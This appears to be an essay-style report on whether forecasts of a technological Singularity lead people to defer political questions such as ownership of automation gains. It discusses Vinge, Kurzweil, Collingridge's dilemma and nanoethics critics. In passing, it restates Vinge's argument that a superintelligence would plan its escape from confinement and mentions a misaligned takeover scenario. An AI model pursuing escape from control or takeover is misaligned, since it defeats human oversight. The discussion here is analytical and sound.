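# Does forecasting a technological Singularity postpone today's political questions?

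## What it means to leave a political question until after the Singularity

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called it a point where "our old models must be discarded". If such a change is coming soon, much of present politics can look provisional. Some forecasters have said or implied that ethical and political questions about technology can wait until machines more intelligent than people exist. Critics in philosophy and in science studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other, object that this view shuts down public debate while there are still choices to make.

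People disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a political question put off until AGI arrives has no agreed due date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Musser, in the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found one researcher who dates AGI to the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and others who think today's machines still fall short. That same month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke in similar terms about the company's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that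 no generally accepted test exists.

Superintelligence is a system far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom (quoted in an Alignment Forum entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala). Some forecasters expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because machines that can do research could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. They call this an intelligence explosion. The transition, whatever name a forecaster gives it, is the period in which such machines arrive and take effect.

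Governance is how a society steers a technology, through laws, taxes, regulators, public funding, treaties, and the rules companies set for themselves. Genus and Stirling (2018) note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that an earlier generation of scholars called this "social control".

Who owns the gains from automation is an ordinary question of governance. When a company replaces its call centre with software, the savings go to its shareholders, its customers or the software's makers, and the former staff get nothing unless a law or a contract gives them a share. A legislature could change that now. *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the American public own half of the AI companies. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) argued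 that a tax would be the best way to make the public a co-owner. If the legislature instead waited until the machines had arrived and the gains were visible, existing property law would divide the gains in the meantime.

### Four reasons for waiting

People give at least four different reasons for leaving a political question until after the Singularity. The division into four is this report's own, and it serves only to compare the writers' arguments.

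Sometimes the reason for waiting is that nobody can know enough now to decide well. In the modest version of this argument, evidence is on its way, and a legislature that waits five years will know which jobs software has taken and which firms have profited. Waiting is then ordinary prudence, and it works if the evidence arrives while the choice is still available. In the radical version, nothing people know today bears on life after the transition. Vinge wrote of "an opaque wall across the future". This version may undermine the case for waiting, since a person who can know nothing about that future cannot know that the question will be any easier then.

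Another reason to wait is that wiser minds may decide better later. On this view, people today lack judgement, which more facts would not supply, and future people or machines will reason better about a just division of wealth than any present parliament. This assumes that the wiser minds will exist, that somebody with power will listen to them, and that a better answer is worth more than one people have reached for themselves. Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a reason to doubt the last assumption. He argues that a superintelligence could be safe and still do decisive damage to democracy by relieving the public of control over its own life.

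Others expect that nobody will have to decide the question, because machines will have removed whatever made it a problem. If AI makes goods so cheap that everyone lives well, for example, who owns the robots may come to seem unimportant. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that an intelligence explosion could bring enormous gains in wealth, and that those gains could end up in only a few hands. Abundance makes the ownership question unimportant only if somebody has already answered it tolerably well. Anyone who counts on a problem disappearing also can't easily plead ignorance of the future, because they are making a fairly confident forecast.

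The remaining reason is priority, the view that only the transition itself matters now. Somebody who holds this view can accept that the ownership question is real, answerable and here to stay, and still want attention and money to go to surviving the transition, above all to alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an objection to their own position that combines priority with disappearance. According to this objection, a catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would take over, and no other problem would matter. If superintelligence is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems, so alignment is the only thing to prepare for now. The argument assumes that every other question will stay open until aligned superintelligence exists, so it fails wherever there is lock-in, a state in which an early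 choice can no longer be reversed in practice.

### What the critics have to show

The critics' charge contains three claims, though they tend to present it as a single complaint. Evidence for one claim may not support another.

One claim is that forecasters say political questions can wait. A critic can settle whether they do by reading the forecasters' writings closely. Because a forecast that machines will surpass people by some date is not itself advice to postpone tax reform, the critic needs a passage that gives such advice, or at least a forecast that implies it with few added assumptions.

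Another is that waiting is a mistake. No amount of quotation shows this. It depends on how much more people will know later, what the delay costs and who bears the cost, and whether the choice will still be there. The answer can differ from question to question, and sometimes waiting is right. Lazar, whose essay is a defence of thinking ahead, concedes that ethics is probably a bad guide once it looks past what anyone can reasonably foresee from present technology and institutions. (He thinks that radically transformative AI may well fall within those limits.)

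Another claim is that saying so closes debate, meaning that it makes a question seem settled, pointless or premature, so that the public no longer argues about it or acts on it. Genus and Stirling similarly describe the "closing down" of governance through predictions and promises. A forecast could have this effect by encouraging technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. Few people campaign against what they think is inevitable. But whether this happens depends on how legislators, voters, journalists and funders respond, which a critic cannot establish by reading the forecaster. Bills, hearings, press coverage and opinion polls are better evidence. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans support requiring AI firms to share their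 wealth. This makes it hard to say that the public had stopped thinking about ownership by the summer of 2026, but it cannot show how many more people would have pressed for a law if nobody had been predicting AGI.

Either claim can be true without the other. A forecaster may advise waiting and be ignored. Another may urge immediate action on some future danger and still draw attention away from every other issue because the danger is so absorbing.

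Deferral means leaving a question that could be decided now until after the transition. It differs from displacement, which means losing sight of a present question because attention has moved to an imagined future. A parliamentary committee defers a tax on automation if it considers the tax and votes to return to it once AGI exists. The members know what they have put off, and an opponent can attack their reasons. If the committee instead spends the whole session on machines that might escape human control, and the tax never reaches the agenda, the tax has been displaced. An opponent then has no argument to rebut, because nobody has argued that the tax can wait.

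The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a complaint of this second kind about the ethics of nanotechnology in 2007, and critics of AI forecasting have repeated it since. Lazar calls the idea that attention to future risks takes attention from current harms "wrong on every level", because whether one cause detracts from another or helps it is an empirical matter. He is right that the complaint needs evidence, but his confident dismissal of it needs evidence for the same reason.

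### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of timing is older than the argument about AI, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs the reasoning in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid harm from a technology only if they know that it does or will do harm and can still change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, control had, in his words, "become costly and slow".

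Collingridge argued that technologies become harder to change through entrenchment, as they come to depend on one another and changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, gives more weight to politics, arguing that by the time a technology's harm is clear, it has gained constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

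Both sides of the argument about waiting can use Collingridge's dilemma. Those who would wait stress how little anyone knows early on, and can add that early rules may become entrenched, while those who would act stress how hard it is to change anything later. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a proposal for measuring how well countries have prepared for the possibility of conscious AI, concludes directly from the dilemma that the time to build institutions is now. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma" but don't recommend a policy. They write that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Their restraint seems correct as a reading of Collingridge, because his dilemma identifies two difficulties but doesn't establish which is greater.

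A forecast of a Singularity changes the dilemma. With the car, knowledge grew over decades while control weakened gradually, so there was a long period in which people knew something and could still do something. If Vinge was right about runaway change, the knowledge and the loss of control would arrive almost together, leaving very little of that middle period. That seems a strong reason to act early, but someone who expects a helpful superintelligence can answer that the machines will make late change easy. Much of the disagreement about waiting is over whether late control will be as hard as it was with cars or almost effortless.

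*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) rightly insists that Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He gave up on prediction and recommended keeping options open and making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of his work. The neglected part bears directly on deferral, because leaving a question alone does not necessarily keep it open. Collingridge warned that time itself is a "powerful closer of options". A tax on automation that expires after five years is easy to correct, while thirty years of untaxed accumulation might be very hard to correct, even though no legislature voted for it.

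Croy objects that the remedy still requires forecasting, because decisions that are easy to correct cost more, and nobody can tell how much extra to spend on them without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy responds to the problem by denying that people are ever simply ignorant or simply too late. Knowledge comes in degrees, and the effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of the petrol car in 1908.

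The regulatory record mostly supports this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many dangers well, particularly where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant. They have done worse where the cause of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people and politicians responded, and where the technology's capabilities were diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI looks like a hard case on most of these counts. Some political questions about it look easier, at least in the knowledge they require. Legislators can understand shares and taxes without understanding machine minds, so pleading ignorance, though persuasive about how a superintelligence would behave, may be a weak argument about who gets paid.

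### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case, from Vinge's 1993 paper to the recent American dispute over state AI laws. What did someone propose to postpone, and did they say so or only imply it? Was their reason that we know too little now, that wiser judges will exist later, that the problem will disappear, or that the transition must come first? Who objected, and did they object to deferral or to displacement? How did the forecasters or their defenders reply? Did people actually stop arguing about the question, or stop acting on it?

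## Vinge and Kurzweil: forecasting an event beyond which prediction fails

Vernor Vinge presented his paper on the Singularity at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He forecast that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range of dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could happen in four ways: a computer might become intelligent, a large network might "wake up" along with its users, people might join so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his forecast on how steadily computers had improved over the previous few decades.

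Vinge argued for runaway change by comparing speeds. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials even faster, he thought, would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals, and would build better minds in even less time. The statistician I. J. Good had described this "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and Vinge drew out what it meant for prediction. The "opaque wall" in his paper is first of all a difficulty for science-fiction writers, who could once set their wildest ideas a million years ahead but now found that careful extrapolation reached the unknowable within decades.

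### What Vinge left to the future

Vinge thought governments could do little to prevent the Singularity. If it can happen, he wrote, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected confinement to fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have nearly two years to plan its escape for every minute that passed outside. He didn't trust rules built into the machine either, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

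Vinge's argument applies to rivals who cannot hold one another to an agreement. It explains why one country's ban would fail if others went ahead, but Vinge did not discuss treaties or inspections, and he asserted without argument that all governments acting together would fail too. The argument also covers only whether anyone builds the machines. A law about who owns them could remain in force despite the competition to build them, though the same competition may push governments to keep taxes low.

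Near the end, in the passage that looks most like a dismissal of ethics, Vinge predicts that some moral concepts will stop fitting, but he does not advise anyone to stop using them in the meantime. He calls the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil" because he thinks that frame presupposes separate, unchanging minds that exchange little information through speech and writing. If minds could merge, or copy parts of themselves into one another, it would often be unclear who had wronged whom. A law against theft, for example, requires an owner and a thief, and there may be neither when two minds merge and later separate. Vinge still expects certain notions of ethics to apply, and he suggests that the bandwidth between minds might help to distinguish self from other.

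He also thought that people could influence how the Singularity came about. The abstract to another copy of the paper, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), raises the question of whether events can be guided if they can't be avoided. He answered that "we are the initiators", and compared this to setting off an avalanche with a small push, which people can choose without being sure which push is right. He proposed research projects in "intelligence amplification", the use of machines to make people cleverer. These included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, decision tools that the user could guide as well as consult, and software for group work. He had hoped that this path would prove clearly safer than building a separate AI, but he admitted that he could not show it, and he wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

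Vinge mentioned the political problem of a sinister elite but did not pursue it. He also expected automation to take increasingly high-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true and a shrinking fraction of people did all the productive work, but he wrote nothing about wages, taxes or ownership. A critic could say that his forecast displaced these political questions. The omissions are weak evidence of that, though, because a short paper for an aerospace symposium need not contain a labour policy, and Vinge never wrote that such a policy could wait.

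Vinge (2007) came closer to deferral fourteen years later in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the slides for a talk in a series on long-term thinking. He called events after the Singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" and added that this makes long-term thinking impractical if a Singularity happens. But he spent the rest of the talk on futures without one, where planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which large software projects had failed so badly that demand for better chips disappeared, and ageing enthusiasts in 2040 asked where the Singularity was. After that might come a return to nuclear standoff, a golden age of peaceful prosperity, or a long cycle of collapse and recovery, which he found much more plausible than the golden age.

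He drew practical advice for the present from these scenarios. His first priority was avoiding existential catastrophe. He also wanted research into longer lives, partly because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to care what happens then. He urged his audience to reject any major programme for sending people into space that did not first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold. He gave this advice even though he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

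Vinge therefore deferred very little. He gave up on planning for the period after the event but not for the decades before it, so a reader who concludes that tax reform can wait is adding an inference Vinge did not make. He is more open to the charge of closing debate about whether to build such machines, because that debate is pointless if competition defeats every prohibition.

### Kurzweil's timetable

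The inventor Ray Kurzweil replaced Vinge's range with specific dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and put the Singularity at 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). By the Singularity he meant a merger of human and machine intelligence, so people would take part in it.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, attribute Kurzweil's confidence to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil accepts that a single technology grows quickly and then levels off, tracing an S-shaped curve. But he holds that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, and that each curve is steeper than the last, so the whole sequence grows exponentially. He extends this law back through the evolution of brains to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. Theodore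 Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, adds that the method leaves a lot of room for choice, because Kurzweil himself picks the milestones that, on his law, lie further apart the further back one looks.

Kurzweil answered political objections in both books. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil replied in 2005 that only a totalitarian government could enforce a general ban, and that the ban would drive the work underground. He accepted narrower restrictions and wanted more spending on defences. He answered the objection that governments might regulate progress to a halt by arguing that restrictions such as those on stem-cell research redirect progress without stopping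 it. When critics objected that only the rich would benefit, he replied that new technologies are expensive at first, when they work badly, but become cheap by the time they work well.

In 2024 Kurzweil responded to worries about jobs by pointing out that American spending on the social safety net had grown for decades under both parties, and he expected it to keep growing. He also wrote that protecting and improving human governance and social institutions is the most important thing people can do to keep AI safe, so he does not want political questions postponed.

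Kurzweil's treatment of inequality is more vulnerable, because there he expects the problem to disappear. Falling prices have let poor people buy mobile phones without giving them shares in the phone companies. Safety nets grew because legislatures voted for them, often after long political fights, but Kurzweil projects the trend forward as though it would continue without such fights. He does not tell anyone to stop campaigning, but if many people shared his confidence, fewer of them would see a reason to start.

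### Inevitability and its critics

Critics call this way of thinking technological determinism. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) distinguishes its strong form from a weak form, in which society can push back but technical momentum still has more influence. Kurzweil's law is close to the strong form. Vinge is harder to classify because he attributed the inevitability partly to human competitiveness, which makes people a cause of an event they cannot prevent. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it, though Vinge would presumably have answered that competition always leads someone to go through.

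The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a well-known study of the belief that technology runs by itself. In his 2002 essay *Are Humans Obsolete?*, he objected that writers who present the replacement of humanity as the next step in evolution leave the public with nothing to decide. His objection is that they close debate, and it holds even if they never advised postponing political questions.

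The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia was more suspicious of motives. According to *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025), he compared technologists who sound the alarm about their own creations to firefighters who start fires, and suggested in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017) that they might be acting from a taste for excess, for publicity, or for the political advantage of the large technology companies. In an interview about the book, La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he said he was convinced that there is "no determinism with regard to machines". He worried instead that democratic states have territories and strict rules, while the digital world gives power to forces that answer to nobody. An essay in the French online review La Vie des idées (2025) similarly urges readers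 to abandon the ideology of the Singularity, with its fantasy future, and to ask instead how today's language industries are changing the way people read, write and think together.

Ganascia's worry about unaccountable power does not depend on why companies predict a Singularity. Their motives prove little, because a company that profits from a prediction may still be right.

Alfred Nordmann gave the most detailed version of the displacement argument in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), a year after he had criticised the ethics of nanotechnology. He began by denying that progress had sped up. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and in her lifetime child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen mainly the arrival of computers.

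He then showed how extrapolation goes wrong. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40 bits, or five letters. At that rate of growth, people would be able to send thoughts to a computer as fast as they speak by 2020. The calculation leaves out how tiring it is to concentrate on each letter.

Another of Nordmann's examples concerns ethics. Small chips can take more and more measurements from a single drop of blood, so people began to worry that doctors would have to tell patients about future diseases that nobody could cure. But predicting such diseases from the measurements would require great advances in biology, which the chips do not bring. Nordmann concluded that such visions divert public debate from the real problems of technologies already in use, which "belong to the here and now".

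The example shows that a bad forecast can produce a spurious moral problem, but not that anyone neglected a real one as a result. Nordmann named no question that a parliament or a newspaper had dropped. A reader who replied under the article listed dozens of changes since 1957, from plastic to container shipping, and then made a different objection, which the article does not answer. He wrote that past acceleration is only supporting evidence and that the argument for a Singularity depends on whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself.

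Fisher and Severini try to explain why such exchanges make no progress. They argue that people who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about history, and that technical expertise will not settle the matter. Every position, they find, depends on answers to the same questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path innovation follows. To answer the question about innovation, they compare bottlenecks with the innovations that overcome them. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, growth is steady if the two keep pace, and something like a Singularity results if innovations multiply faster. They put a heavy burden of proof on those who are certain of that last outcome, but they also criticise sceptics such as Modis, who fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent.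 By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the American figure was about 92 per cent and still rising.

Their main political point is that believing AGI is inevitable can make it so. Companies and states that think AGI is certain will race to have it first. If it does become unavoidable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to.

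It is less clear that talk of inevitability makes the public passive. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, trace the idea of unavoidable AI from the 1960s through Vinge and Kurzweil to recent manifestos, and argue that it narrows the range of policies people consider. Their evidence is one text from each of three camps, which cannot show how legislators responded. Their argument is complicated by a study they cite, in which Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but also concluded that the state had to lead and intervene.

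Sceptics can also shut down debate. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complained that critics dismissed worries about AI as "Rapture of the Nerds" nonsense and that an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites. He thought such attacks made even discussing the subject seem illegitimate.

### What follows from an opaque wall

Eden explains the unknowability of the Singularity by comparing it to a black hole. No light escapes from beyond a black hole's event horizon, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. The comparison suggests an absolute limit on knowledge, but physicists use the word "singularity" more modestly. According to a note from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the word is shorthand for the unknown core of a black hole, which looks singular in the best present theory and would turn out not to be singular in a better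 one. On this reading, a singularity marks the point where a particular theory fails.

Vinge wavered between the two. He wrote of the unknowable, but he also described possible extinction, immortality, and minds joined by fast connections.

Suppose first that we can know nothing about life after the Singularity. A government deciding whether to tax automation must compare the effects of taxing and not taxing, both before and after the Singularity. It has no reason to think the later effects of taxing would be better or worse than those of not taxing. If it treats them as equal, they cancel out, and the decision depends on the ordinary effects over the next few years. Some philosophers would refuse to treat the unknown effects as equal and would call them incomparable. That does not help the case for waiting, because waiting also has unknown effects after the Singularity.

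Complete ignorance does count against plans that cost money now and pay off only much later. In an invented example, a flood barrier costs 10 units today and will save 40 units in 2070. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a Singularity will make it useless before then, the expected saving is still 16 units, and the barrier is worth building. Above 75 per cent it is not. Vinge could call long-term thinking impractical in this sense, and the same reasoning explains why he continued to think about the long term, since he was not sure that the Singularity would come. But the argument does not apply to a tax that would raise money next year.

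Even if nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would solve a problem, people may still be able to predict that it will succeed, provided they know its goal. A chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win, because the beginner knows that the grandmaster is trying to win. A defender of waiting who expects a superintelligence to divide wealth justly must likewise know that it will aim at justice, or that it will obey somebody who does. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

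One contributor to the collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* thought that most of humanity would take no part in a Singularity, because "a simple resistive term" is enough to make any singularity non-singular. By that he meant glitches, power failures and the hostility of those left behind. The few who did take part would still need to protect their physical necessities from the rest, so much of politics would remain recognisable.

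### The forecasting record

The older forecasts of machine intelligence predicted it too early. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal consumption in the 1900s, expected the pace of progress to become practically infinite by 2025. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. According to The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine.

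Vinge's range runs until 2030, so in December 2026 it has about four years left. In parts of mathematics, machines have already gone beyond what people had managed. Understanding AI (November 2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Days later an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, another question that had been open for decades, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

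The same generation of models makes mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant. Most of the errors were in visual perception. The Singularity has not happened by the definition Vinge used in 2007, which requires machines to surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension.

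There are signs of the acceleration he expected. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). In Fisher and Severini's terms, innovations are outrunning bottlenecks in at least one field, though a doubled rate of improvement is still far from a runaway beyond any hope of control.

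Mass technological unemployment has not arrived either. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put American unemployment at 4.0 per cent. But the signs of failure that Vinge listed have not appeared either. In 1993 he wrote that if no Singularity was coming, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". In his Age of Failed Dreams, software projects collapsed, but in 2026 AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

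The critics' own predictions have mostly fared worse. In The UNESCO Courier, Ganascia attributed the idea of general machine intelligence to "a fertile imagination", inspired more by science fiction than by scientific reality. Leroux and Larivée wrote in 2025 that AI only processes what people already know and cannot make scientific progress by itself, a claim refuted by AI's work in mathematics in late 2026.

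Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still guessed too low. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he also guessed too low. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

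Company leaders erred in the other direction, but only slightly, which weakens the case for discounting their forecasts because of their interests. However, Todd scored benchmarks and revenue over just eighteen months, so his results are little evidence of whether Kurzweil is right about 2045, or whether society will become unrecognisable by then. They do make it hard to dismiss rapid progress as a fantasy. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Fisher and Severini quote, reported that the vast majority of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's optimism. Some researchers now think that AGI already exists, three years ahead of Kurzweil's date for human-level machines.

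### Do the critics need the forecasts to be wrong?

Nordmann's argument depends heavily on the forecasts being wrong. If the Singularity is a product of bad extrapolation, then attention to it is wasted, and public debate should return to real problems. The argument weakens once some of the predicted machines exist, because the ethics of machines that outdo mathematicians has become a present problem. Ganascia's argument has a similar weakness wherever he relies on general AI being a myth.

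In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that superintelligent AI and eternal life are less likely within a century than enthusiasts suppose. His other claim, which could be right even if he is wrong about the timing, was that these possibilities do not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change.

Errors in timing matter to anyone considering waiting. If a legislature in the 1960s had put off a tax on automation until Good's ultraintelligent machine appeared, it would have gone without the revenue for about sixty years. Forecasts have been too early in some decades and too late in others, so nobody can reliably predict how long a delay until the Singularity would last. That is a drawback of waiting even if the event eventually comes.

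Even an accurate forecast of the Singularity would not justify postponing political questions. If transformative machines are only a few years away, waiting for them means a shorter delay, but there are also fewer years in which to act before their owners become too rich or too powerful to tax. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the choice will still be open afterwards and who will then be making it, and knowing the date would not settle either question.

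## Nanotechnology: when ethics moved to an imagined future

Philosophers were already arguing in the 2000s about whether to discuss the ethics of machines that did not exist. Their test case was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre. The term covered antibacterial surfaces and ever smaller computer chips, but also the hope of molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble almost anything atom by atom. Ethicists could write about either, and which they chose became controversial.

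### From too little ethics to too much

In 2003 three University of Toronto researchers, Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer (the Canadian bioethicist, not the Princeton philosopher), complained that "as the science leaps ahead, the ethics lags behind". They had found few serious publications on the social and ethical implications of nanotechnology. They wanted more work on ethics partly to keep the technology going, because they thought that only closing the gap immediately would prevent a moratorium on nanomaterials.

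They got it, and six years later Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. According to *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022), American and European public institutions paid for such work because they remembered the trouble over genomics and worried about how the public would receive the next new science. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, called this worry "nanophobia-phobia".

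Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, describes the early stages of nanoethics as a search for legitimacy. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* compared the new field unfavorably with bioethics, which began in earnest in the 1960s, after decades of advances in modern biotechnology and millennia of medicine. Nanoethicists had much less to examine, and many of them turned to human enhancement, such as longer lives, sharper memories, and brains connected to machines.

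Newspapers did the same. In January 2006 The Guardian said there was no stop button in the race to re-engineer human beings. It predicted that within thirty years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. Alfred Nordmann noticed that the article treated this prediction as sober because other people were predicting even greater changes, and did not rely on cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

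### How the "if" disappears

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) traced much of this literature to a single faulty step. A writer begins with a conditional, such as "if molecular manufacturing becomes possible within 20 to 50 years, it will bring global abundance". The writer then drops the "if" and concludes that people need to prepare for abundance and reorganise their economies. Nordmann called this step foreshortening the conditional, and ethics that depends on it speculative ethics.

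If molecular manufacturing would bring abundance but is itself merely possible, then abundance is merely possible too. Anyone who wants governments to prepare for it also has to say how likely the technology is and what the preparation would cost. Nordmann complained that writers skipped this step, and that the urgency of the consequences they described hid the omission.

Nordmann's sharpest example was life extension. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to defeat ageing, had said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. Nordmann accepted that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. In the foreshortened version of this argument, anyone who doubts today that research will soon bring immortality becomes an accomplice to murder, and everybody is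 obliged to support the research however poor its chances. The doubter questions a forecast and is accused of a moral wrong. As the philosopher Rebecca Roache later pointed out, this accusation was Nordmann's own caricature, since he did not attribute it to de Grey or anyone else.

Nordmann also listed ways that writers made a remote future look close. One was to cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Nordmann granted that this had been roughly true for decades, but he thought that was because the chip industry used the law as a roadmap. Ray Kurzweil's graphs extend the same curve to all of technology, which has no common roadmap. A reader who accepts the graphs will expect everything on the curve to arrive soon, without needing evidence about any particular invention.

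In 2007 Nordmann also raised a deeper objection to predicting thought transmission from the brain interface that paralysed patients use to spell out words. Thoughts have content, and according to some theories of language, content exists only between people who share a language, so no scan of one brain could find it. If those theories are right, faster spelling is not progress towards transmitting thoughts, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

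Other writers presented enhancement as something familiar. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had argued that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport were all attempts to transcend human nature. On that view, objecting to brain implants makes no more sense than objecting to plumbing. Nordmann replied that plumbing and railways make the world easier for weak, slow creatures without changing them, whereas the technologies that enthusiasts imagined would remove the weakness itself. His distinction is useful but less clear-cut than he needed it to be. He counted vaccination as an ordinary aid, although it changes the body, often for years, and he admitted that readers would think of counterexamples.

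### Who has to prove what

Nordmann also accused Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two philosophers who defended cognitive enhancement, of reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 they had proposed a "reversal test" for people who oppose raising human intelligence by technical means. The test begins with the question of whether these people would also oppose lowering it. If they would, they seem to believe that the present level is best, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Bostrom and Ord thought that people who could not explain the coincidence probably had status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

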